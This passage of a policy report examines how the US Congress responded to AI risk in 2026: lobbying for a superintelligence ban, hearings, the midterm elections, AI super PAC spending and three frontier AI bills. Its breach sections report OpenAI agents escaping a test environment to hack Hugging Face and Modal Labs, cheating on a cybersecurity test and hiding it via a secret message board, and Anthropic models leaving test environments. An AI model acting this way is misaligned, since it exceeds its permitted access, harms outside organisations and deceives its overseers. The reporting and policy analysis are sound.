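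The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for safety rules on advanced AI, said that when it raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, congressional staff tended to respond with blank stares and the meeting soon ended. This account predates the incidents of 2026. Asked what might change their minds, the group guessed that a unilateral US moratorium would need months of protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War. It thought a smaller movement might be enough if there were credible evidence that Britain, the European Union and China would join, because many people fear that a pause would let rivals overtake the United States. The group called this speculation, since it had not been studying attitudes to a moratorium, and suggested asking PauseAI.

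PauseAI is a volunteer movement that wants an international pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and its US organisation encourages supporters to contact Congress. There appear to be no published totals comparable to ControlAI's, so it is hard to tell whether its volunteers have had a better reception than the Center for AI Policy did.

A member can agree to a briefing, listen politely and still think a ban is impossible, so ControlAI's success in getting meetings is consistent with the centre's experience. Since the centre gave its account, however, the Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026 has shown that at least two members of Congress now support a ban. Evidence of public demand for that bill is harder to find. *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a letter on Resistbot, a service that forwards messages to officials, lists 271 signers, though one unpromoted letter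 is a poor measure of public opinion.

Supporters of modest rules can point to the Kill Switch Act's Republican sponsor, who described it as "achievable policy". A company can keep selling its models while maintaining the ability to shut them down, and Congress can require that ability without China's agreement. An international ban would need other countries to cooperate, and a formal treaty would need the approval of two thirds of the senators voting. As with the chatbot bills, though, members could pass a kill switch requirement and tell voters they had acted.

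ControlAI's campaigns suggest that a milder request attracts support more easily. The British version of its *Campaign Statement* has 125 signatures, but it asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and does not mention a ban, so signing it does not imply support for one. The German version calls for a prohibition and lists one supporter, the legislator Matthias Mieves. The German campaign is newer and has only one employee, which could explain much of the gap.

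The disagreement is partly about why legislators haven't acted. Miotti and colleagues think the main obstacle is ignorance, because almost nobody who understands the danger wants to risk extinction. They estimate a 10 percent chance of obtaining an international ban with $50 million a year and about 30 percent with $500 million, but they say in a footnote that these probabilities come "mostly" from gut feeling. Readers objected to this when ControlAI posted the plan online as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. Another reader objected that the plan treats a conflict of interests as a misunderstanding.

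Each explanation probably applies to different people. Many legislators had never heard the case for extinction risk before ControlAI explained it, and about half of the British politicians it briefed then signed a statement. However, AI companies can brief legislators too. An AI executive may already understand the argument and still think the risk is small, or that a rival will build superintelligence anyway, so more information is unlikely to change their mind.

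## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and the calls for hearings

In July 2026, people who warn that humans could lose control of AI gained a real example. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Hundreds of them worked together and tried to hide what they had done, and OpenAI did not notice for about a week. The harm was limited, but one of the world's leading AI companies had lost control of its own agents, and later agents will be more capable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

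Within three weeks, AI employees, advocacy groups and House Democrats had asked the government to act. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. There is no sign of a House hearing on the breach before the November election, and little sign that constituents pressed for the Senate hearing.

### Letters in July and August

On July 28, a week after the disclosure, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories passed 1,200 the next day. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted the tools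 ready in case a slowdown became necessary. Their central request was not for an immediate pause or a hearing.

Two other letters followed on July 31. About 40 organisations and ten individuals, most of them academics, asked Congress to open an investigation immediately and to consider binding rules for testing frontier AI. The signatories included AI groups such as the Future of Life Institute, as well as climate campaigners and a voice actors' association. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) also urged Congress to leave states free to adopt stronger protections.

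In the other letter, two members of Congress asked Altman for a briefing but did not mention a hearing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat.

On August 10, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to work with committees to schedule open hearings "immediately". The 19 signatories, all Democrats, wanted the chief executives of the largest AI companies to answer questions under oath. They cited the OpenAI breach, three incidents in which Anthropic's models left a test environment to hack another organisation, and the threat of mass unemployment.

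Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who led that letter, also wrote to OpenAI the same day, asking the company to release its logs and answer a list of questions by August 24 (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). OpenAI replied on August 31. Two days later Casar (2026) told Altman that the reply was "insufficient", because OpenAI had included no logs and had not said how often its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet. He set a new deadline of September 15, but as a member of the minority party he had no subpoena power to enforce it.

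By then Congress was mostly away. Irwin (2026) reported on September 4, in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, that no committee was moving towards a hearing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Lori Trahan had also called for one, but a congressional aide told Irwin that the requests had disappeared "into the August recess void". The Senate was not due back until September 14. House leaders had returned briefly to pass a funding bill, then cancelled two more weeks of session so that members could campaign, which left the House one week in Washington before the election.

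### Briefings, roundtables and hearings

Members of Congress could discuss the breach in several ways without a committee chair's consent. In late July, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, arranged to meet Altman and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, in his office. His spokesperson would not say what was on the agenda, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*.

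Sanders invited senators from both parties to a private one-hour briefing on September 16. The announced speakers were the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the breach. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was scheduled to speak. A private briefing can inform senators, but it leaves no public record and does not pressure companies to explain themselves.

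Sanders had used a more public format in April, a panel of Chinese and American computer scientists. He complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the danger of extinction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. That is a little unfair, since Schumer held a forum on catastrophic risk in 2023, though few senators attended.

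On April 16 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee also held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and other guests on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". The news account reproduced in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026) shows that some House members of both parties were worried about catastrophic risk three months before the breach. But a roundtable is informal, and guests usually don't testify under oath.

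| Date in 2026 | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| April | Sanders's panel of Chinese and American scientists | Public event held by one senator |
| April 16 | House Oversight subcommittee on AI and American power | Roundtable |
| June 4 | House Homeland Security subcommittee on AI and cybersecurity | Hearing, before the breach became public |
| Late July | Warner's invitation to Altman and Huang | Private meetings |
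| July 31 | Ogles and Ramirez write to OpenAI | Request for a briefing |
| August 10 | Casar and colleagues write to Speaker Johnson | Request for hearings |
| September 16 | Sanders's invitation to senators | Private briefing |
| September 30 | Hawley's subcommittee on rogue AI | Hearing |

According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape*, Ogles's subcommittee held a hearing in June on how frontier models were changing cybersecurity. It heard from Google, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and a security start-up. The subcommittee had therefore studied the subject recently and could have taken up the breach.

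### A proposed ban and a search for a compromise

In early September, Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Both sponsors were in the minority in their chambers, and Irwin said the recent AI bills were "not going anywhere".

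The talks in the Senate Commerce Committee had a better chance of producing a law in 2026. Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Semafor reports that he was also working with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, on legislation against catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Cruz controlled whether the committee would mark up the bill, and Thune controlled whether it would get a floor vote.

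The negotiators' draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, as the Kids Online Safety Act would for social media companies. It would also have overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Obernolte–Trahan draft in the House also combined federal safety rules with limits on the states.

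The draft divided the groups whose support it needed. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was its strongest backer, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups said the talks risked letting the industry police itself. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, made her objections public on September 9 (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Cruz was negotiating with Klobuchar instead of Cantwell, so a deal with Klobuchar would not necessarily have won the support of the committee's other Democrats.

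On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Eight days later Cantwell published her own framework, which would give the federal government a role in testing AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). Her emphasis suggests one dispute was over whether companies or the government should check the models. Republicans had enough votes to send a bill out of committee without her but would have needed Democrats to reach 60 votes in the full Senate.

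Supporters of regulation had also failed to agree on a bill in 2023, but this time they had a draft text, an actual incident and the majority leader's involvement. The breach made more senators want to act, but it did not settle whether a federal law should replace state laws, an argument already more than a year old.

### How Hawley's hearing came about

Josh Hawley, whose subcommittee on disaster management is part of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, wrote to Altman on September 9, while the Senate was still in recess, to announce an investigation. He asked 16 questions, with answers due by October 1, and said it was "reckless" of OpenAI not to take more drastic action once it knew about the agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

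Most of the evidence for that charge came from OpenAI itself. In an August 26 report, the company said an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and the internet in late May but did not understand the implications. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests in July, and the agents quickly set up the message board again, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

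Hawley's other stated reason for the inquiry was public warnings from AI researchers. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a widely shared post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) describes how Hawley used these posts to support his inquiry. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* also connects the inquiry to the warnings, and to a bipartisan backlash against frontier AI.

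Richard Blumenthal, who had worked with Hawley on AI since 2023, wrote to Altman the same day. His letter cited newly discovered evidence that OpenAI's agents had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). He also objected that OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, a more powerful model that the company described as "less monitorable". The senators did not need constituents to inform them of the breach, because newspapers, OpenAI and outside researchers were supplying new details every week.

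### What the witnesses told senators

The September 30 hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", had five witnesses. None came from a frontier AI company, though one was a former OpenAI researcher.

| Witness | Position | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Painter | President of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | How the agents coordinated and hid their behaviour |
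| Marius Hobbhahn | Head of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models | Independent tests throughout development; keep models' reasoning readable |
| Paul Ohm | Law professor at Georgetown University | Make developers liable for serious harm without proof of fault |
| Kurt Gaudette | Senior vice president at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm | AI speeds up attacks on utilities that are short of staff and money |
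| Daniel Kokotajlo | Head of the AI Futures Project, formerly at OpenAI | More transparency; less computing power for automating AI research |

Painter told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test and that around 1,200 of them joined a shared message board. He said these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, also reports that he said the agents spent days trying to conceal how they had cheated on the test.

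METR's investigators had only six days of supervised access and could study only the period from June 26 to July 13, according to Casar's September letter. The agents had first reached the internet a month before that period, on May 26. Without Altman, senators had nobody to question who could explain what OpenAI knew in May or how many similar incidents it had found.

Hawley said that he had invited Altman and that Altman had declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived the previous Friday, five days before the hearing, and that the company had held "dozens of meetings" with members of both parties in recent weeks (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Five days is short notice for a chief executive, though the company had apparently made time to meet with members of Congress in private. Hawley's invitation, unlike a subpoena, did not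 oblige Altman to attend.

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, made the most direct proposal for slowing AI development. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to perhaps 10 percent. The rest could go to safety research, useful products and lower prices. Senators could check such a limit more easily than a promise to be careful, if companies had to report how they used their chips. Kokotajlo guessed there was an even chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028.

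### What senators disagreed about

Senators divided most clearly over China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly warned about the Chinese Communist Party. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared the concern and said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China would press ahead, and asked why a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents run loose in its own economy.

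Gallego's point about rogue agents was reasonable, but it addresses only part of the worry, because China's government could keep its own agents under tight control and still gain from an American slowdown. However, Ernst's objection applies more to a pause than to the liability rules and outside audits that took up much of the hearing.

Senators also differed over what kind of law they wanted. Hawley compared AI agents to other products and argued that a company that designs one recklessly should pay for the damage. His planned bill would also make users liable for reckless deployment and confirm that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies. Democrats put more emphasis on preventing harm through mandatory safety standards and reviews. The approaches are compatible, and Hawley has already sponsored a bill with Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department test advanced models.

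Ohm explained why liability might need a new law. State negligence and product-liability rules may already cover some harm by AI agents, but many criminal laws, including hacking laws, require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to software. He suggested strict liability when an agent causes death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, meaning the developer would pay even if it had not been careless. The day before the hearing, a legal group sued OpenAI in a California court over the breach, so judges may start answering some of these questions before Congress does. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

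The immediate legislative results were small. Hawley had announced his liability bill on September 29, so the testimony did not prompt it, and the testing bill Blumenthal promoted was already a year old. Hawley held the hearing a day before OpenAI's answers to his 16 questions were due, which suggests he wanted public attention for the issue at least as much as new facts. The liability bill will probably go to the Judiciary Committee, in which case the subcommittee that held the hearing won't mark it up.

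Also on September 29, Trump and House Speaker Johnson met AI executives behind closed doors, and the executives signed a voluntary commitment to certain safety values. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". At the hearing, Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments.

### Why the Senate acted and the House did not

Party control helps explain which requests succeeded. Casar and his colleagues needed a Republican Speaker to act for them, while Hawley, a Republican, could schedule a hearing himself. But party control alone can't explain why the two chambers differed, since Republicans controlled both. As with the moratorium and the chatbot hearing, control of the agenda mattered more than the number of people asking.

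Hawley's interests best explain why there was a hearing at all. AI had been one of his main subjects since 2023, and he was willing to disagree with Trump and most of his Republican colleagues about regulating it. He was also not on the ballot in 2026, which left him freer than many members in the last weeks of the campaign.

A subcommittee on disaster management is not an obvious place to discuss AI, but it could hold the hearing because its parent committee covers homeland security, including cyberattacks. Hawley could also present the breach as a threat to hospitals and banks. Jurisdiction does not explain the contrast with the House, where Ogles's cybersecurity subcommittee was even better suited to the subject. Ogles was concerned enough to write to OpenAI with a Democrat, but he asked for a briefing instead of holding a hearing.

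Senate chairs had more time to hold hearings than House chairs. The Senate had about three weeks in session between its return on September 14 and the election. *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported on September 18 that House members had gone home early and would not return until after the midterms. A committee can meet during a recess if its chair insists, so a House hearing was difficult but still possible.

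Johnson's attitude probably mattered too. In mid-September he played down his own role and spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies. A House committee chair who wanted to question Altman in public would have had to bring members back during a campaign, without the Speaker's encouragement. Johnson may not have needed to block a hearing, and there is no direct evidence that he did.

### Looking for constituents

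Hardly anyone who called for a hearing mentioned being contacted by constituents. Casar and his colleagues cited security incidents and job losses. Hawley cited OpenAI's report and the researchers' warnings, and Blumenthal cited journalists and outside audits. All of them said the American people deserved answers or faced danger, but politicians say such things whether or not constituents have contacted them.

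The House roundtable in April was similar. Dave Min, a California Democrat, predicted that people "in our districts" would start feeling the effects of AI "very soon"; he was not relaying what they had told him. The clearest statement about constituents came from a guest, the law professor Spencer Overton, who told members that voters were counting on them, not on companies, for protection.

Some constituents probably contacted their members of Congress about the breach. Groups with large grassroots memberships, including Indivisible and Common Cause, had signed Public Citizen's letter, and people were already using ControlAI's website to send letters to Congress. During the August recess, members were also in their districts, where voters could question them in person. If many voters had raised the breach at town halls, members would have had reason to say so when they returned. There appears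 to be no published count of calls, letters or town hall questions about the breach, and Irwin's impression in early September was that most Americans were paying more attention to data centres and surveillance cameras.

The order of events also suggests that experts influenced Hawley more immediately than constituents did. OpenAI's report came out on August 26, the researchers' warnings went viral in the second week of September, and Hawley opened his investigation within days, citing both. Broad public anxiety may still have encouraged him. Coxon's post reached a large audience, and Hawley already had a reputation for confronting technology companies, so he could expect voters to approve. In that case, he would have been anticipating public opinion rather than responding to an organised request from his own state.

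### Why Nvidia's chief executive testified

Another AI executive, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, spent 12 hours on December 1 in a closed interview with members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China. On December 3 he testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls.

Members wanted to know how Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China despite US restrictions. They focused on Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and on Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had complied with export laws and that he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). He also denied giving her confidential information, according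 to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*.

Republican chairs led the questioning in both chambers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, said that Huang's credibility on national security had "taken a serious hit". Michael McCaul, another House Republican, had called the alleged conduct "borderline espionage" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath*). Huang has reported business links to the president's family, but party loyalty evidently did not protect him from the president's fellow Republicans.

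*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows how much the two parties agreed. Tim Scott of South Carolina, the committee's Republican chair, said anyone looking for bipartisanship had found it. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States. Scott also said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records, so the committee may investigate further.

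Concern about China gave senators a reason to demand tougher enforcement in Huang's case, whereas in September it gave them a reason to hesitate over rules for American companies. The committees also had an existing law to enforce, while senators discussing OpenAI were still debating which laws applied to an AI agent. Scott said members of both parties had been raising concerns about chip smuggling for months. The personal relationship then made the story far more prominent and gave members a specific person to question.

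The timing and format also helped. The election was over and both chambers were back in Washington. Huang had just returned as chief executive and had agreed to the House interview, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang to appear Tuesday for closed-door testimony with House committees*. Full committees with authority over export rules also have more leverage over a chip company than Hawley's disaster management subcommittee had over OpenAI. The interview shows that House committee chairs could find time for AI after the election when a subject mattered enough to them.

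There is no evidence that constituents asked for Huang's testimony either. Warren told the hearing that Americans had "spoken loudly" in favour of action on AI and promised to fight for it in the next Congress, but she was referring to AI regulation in general. The committee had called Huang to discuss who was getting Nvidia's chips, not whether the AI systems that run on them are safe.

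## The 2026 midterm elections and the bills that followed

By autumn 2026, several members of Congress wanted stricter rules for frontier AI but did not control the legislative schedule. On November 3, Democrats won control of both chambers, and by early December members had published three detailed proposals for testing the most powerful AI models and blocking dangerous ones. The change in party control probably helps those proposals more than constituents' messages did. But most voters chose candidates for reasons other than AI, and the AI issue that influenced some voters was data centres, not the danger of losing control of AI.

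### What the campaign groups spent

A super PAC is a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the first large super PAC devoted to AI, launched in August 2025 and wants a single federal law to override state AI laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main donors as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million jointly with Anna Brockman.

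Public First, which supports binding rules for frontier AI, launched a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the same network. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, tried to defeat candidates they considered too close to the AI industry.

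By November 6, super PACs focused on AI had reported spending $72.3 million. Gage attributes $27.9 million of this to the industry-backed side and $44.4 million to its opponents, who wanted stricter rules. Later filings may raise both figures. Some of the opponents' money also came from within the industry, since Anthropic's leaders and researchers were among Public First's donors.

AI companies and executives gave far more than these groups spent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts their donations to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors at over $180 million by late September. Some of the difference is Anthropic's restricted money and the more than $20 million that Leading the Future had not spent when the campaign ended. The public record may also be incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading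 the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Even so, AI money was a small part of the election. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) counts about $4 billion in outside spending on House and Senate races by mid-November, and $72.3 million is less than 2 percent of that.

The two main networks concentrated on primaries, where they spent $50.7 million. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in New York City. Bores lost in June. After that the groups became more cautious, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

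Their advertising often left AI out. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, a Leading the Future affiliate promoted a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while an AI-funded ad in Texas praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who benefits from such an ad can find out who paid for it and what the donors want, but voters who see it learn nothing about the candidate's position on AI, so they can't be said to have endorsed or rejected it.

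### Which candidates won

| Group | What it wanted | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One federal law overriding state AI laws | Lost the South Carolina Senate race, Montana's 1st district and North Carolina's 1st; won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier AI | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Defeat of candidates close to the AI industry | All six targets lost, all of them Republicans |
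| Guardrails Alliance | Defeat of candidates close to the AI industry | All five targets lost, four Republicans and one Democrat |

The AI industry spent more on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina than on any other general election candidate. Estimates of what Leading the Future's network spent on her range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

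The party each group backed explains these records better than the group's position on AI does. Democrats won nearly every competitive race. In races with a declared winner, WinSenate, a Democratic super PAC, spent $281.5 million, all of it on the winning side, while its Republican counterpart, SLF PAC, spent $345.1 million, only 3 percent of it on the winning side. Public First supported candidates from both parties who favoured AI rules, and those candidates did about as well as others from their parties. In Florida's 25th district, the Republican it supported lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported.

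The perfect record of the two newer groups is also less impressive than it looks. Both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so their 11 victories were over ten people. Nine of them were Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. The national swing can't easily explain his defeat, but one race isn't enough to establish that AI money caused it.

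Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on a scale from AI sceptic to AI booster. Its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) listed 15 defeated House Republicans, 13 of whom were boosters. The article does not compare them with the Republicans who kept their seats, so the figure does not show whether boosters were more likely to lose. It also appeared the day after the election, when many of the races that Democrats eventually won had no declared winner.

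### How much AI affected the vote

As in polls before the election, voters often called AI important when asked about it alone but placed it low when ranking it against other issues. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last at 1 percent, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

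How people voted is more informative than either figure. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed having a data centre in their community backed Democrats. But most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so opposition to data centres can't explain much of the landslide.

The landslide had many causes besides AI. About four in ten voters said their vote was meant to oppose President Trump, and roughly half called the cost of living and government corruption crucial, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026). AI may have added to some of these complaints. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that anger about data centres feeds a wider anger about prices, because voters mainly object that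 the centres could raise electricity bills. It concedes that Democrats whose ads featured data centres tended to do worse than those whose ads did not. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set the candidates apart. Democrats may also have run these ads mainly in districts that were harder to win.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls AI a "newly prominent issue" but lists it among many factors. These judgments are compatible and fit the voter data better than the claim in The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* that Democrats owed their victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. WilmerHale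 lists the AI worries that candidates campaigned on as lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, and does not include catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

### How data centres became a voting issue

A data centre is a specific local project that opponents can vote on. Residents can see the site, ask how it will affect their electricity bills and water supply, and complain about noise from its cooling systems and generators. A town can also refuse permission to build one without any action by Congress.

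Of the 41 local measures in November, voters approved 27 that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Some Ohio communities banned only data centres using more than 25 megawatts, while others, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centres.

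Electricity costs were one of several motives. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also cites local control. People in Cygnal's focus groups called data centres "soulless" places where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would increase surveillance. When moderators explained that data centres support services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, some participants replied that those services already worked well enough.

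Data centres were also an issue in statewide races. Democrats who took a hard line on them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Greg Abbott, the defeated governor of Texas, had become more sceptical of data centres before the election, which suggests that politicians thought the issue mattered.

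### Towards AI safety or away from it

Opposition to data centres could help AI safety. It shows politicians that they can confront AI companies without losing votes, and it may slow AI development by limiting computing power. The day after the election, the bank Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in US data centre capacity. However, a ban doesn't make any particular model safer, and companies can build in another state or country.

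The data centre issue can also lead members away from AI safety. In the Ohio Senate race, Husted had introduced a bipartisan bill to protect children from harmful chatbots, but his opponent, Sherrod Brown, called him "the face of data centers" and beat him. Husted probably lost mainly because he was a Republican in 2026, but an ambitious politician would still learn more from the race about the risks of supporting data centres than about the rewards of regulating chatbots.

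AI may also become a more partisan subject in Congress if members treat data centres as the main issue, because that is where the parties differ most. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (most sceptical of AI) to 5 (most favourable), Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, while the parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. However, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a Newsweek event that Republican and Democratic voters had made similar choices on the local measures.

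So far, Congress is pursuing data centres and AI safety separately. Broadband Breakfast reported on December 3 that Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, plans a single large bill on data centres' electricity costs, water use and secrecy. The three main bills on frontier AI focus on testing and controlling models. Data centres have therefore not displaced AI safety in the bills being drafted, but they could when leaders choose which bills get floor time. A member whose voters complain about electricity prices can satisfy more of them with Landsman's bill than with a licensing system for AI models.

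### Three bills on frontier AI

All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues call two of them, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills so far. The table is based on their comparison.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act |
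|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Power to block | Government can block dangerous models | Commerce Secretary can block release; emergency orders to halt | No release without a licence |
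| Binding federal safety standards | None | Yes, set by the government | Approval depends on a licence |
| Liability | Not a distinguishing feature | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against others | Not a distinguishing feature |
| Stronger state laws | Left in place | Left in place | Left in place |

The bills differ most in whether a company could release an advanced model while the government was still undecided about it. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would have to wait for approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would evaluate the model, but it would not have to meet any binding federal standard, and the government could stop it only after deciding that it was dangerous.

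The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a company used a model internally. An unreleased model can already write code, run experiments and help to build its successor. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running inside OpenAI, and a licence needed only for public release might not have covered them. The SAFE draft might not have prevented the breach either, since the breach happened during a test, but its liability rule would give a company in Hugging Face's position a clearer way to seek compensation.

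The SAFE draft is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of AI development. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve or how many resources go into building them, and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research. It could also support something like the limit on computing power for AI research that Daniel Kokotajlo proposed to senators in September. But the regulator would decide whether to use these powers, so the draft's effect would depend on who ran the agency and how much pressure companies and the White House put on it.

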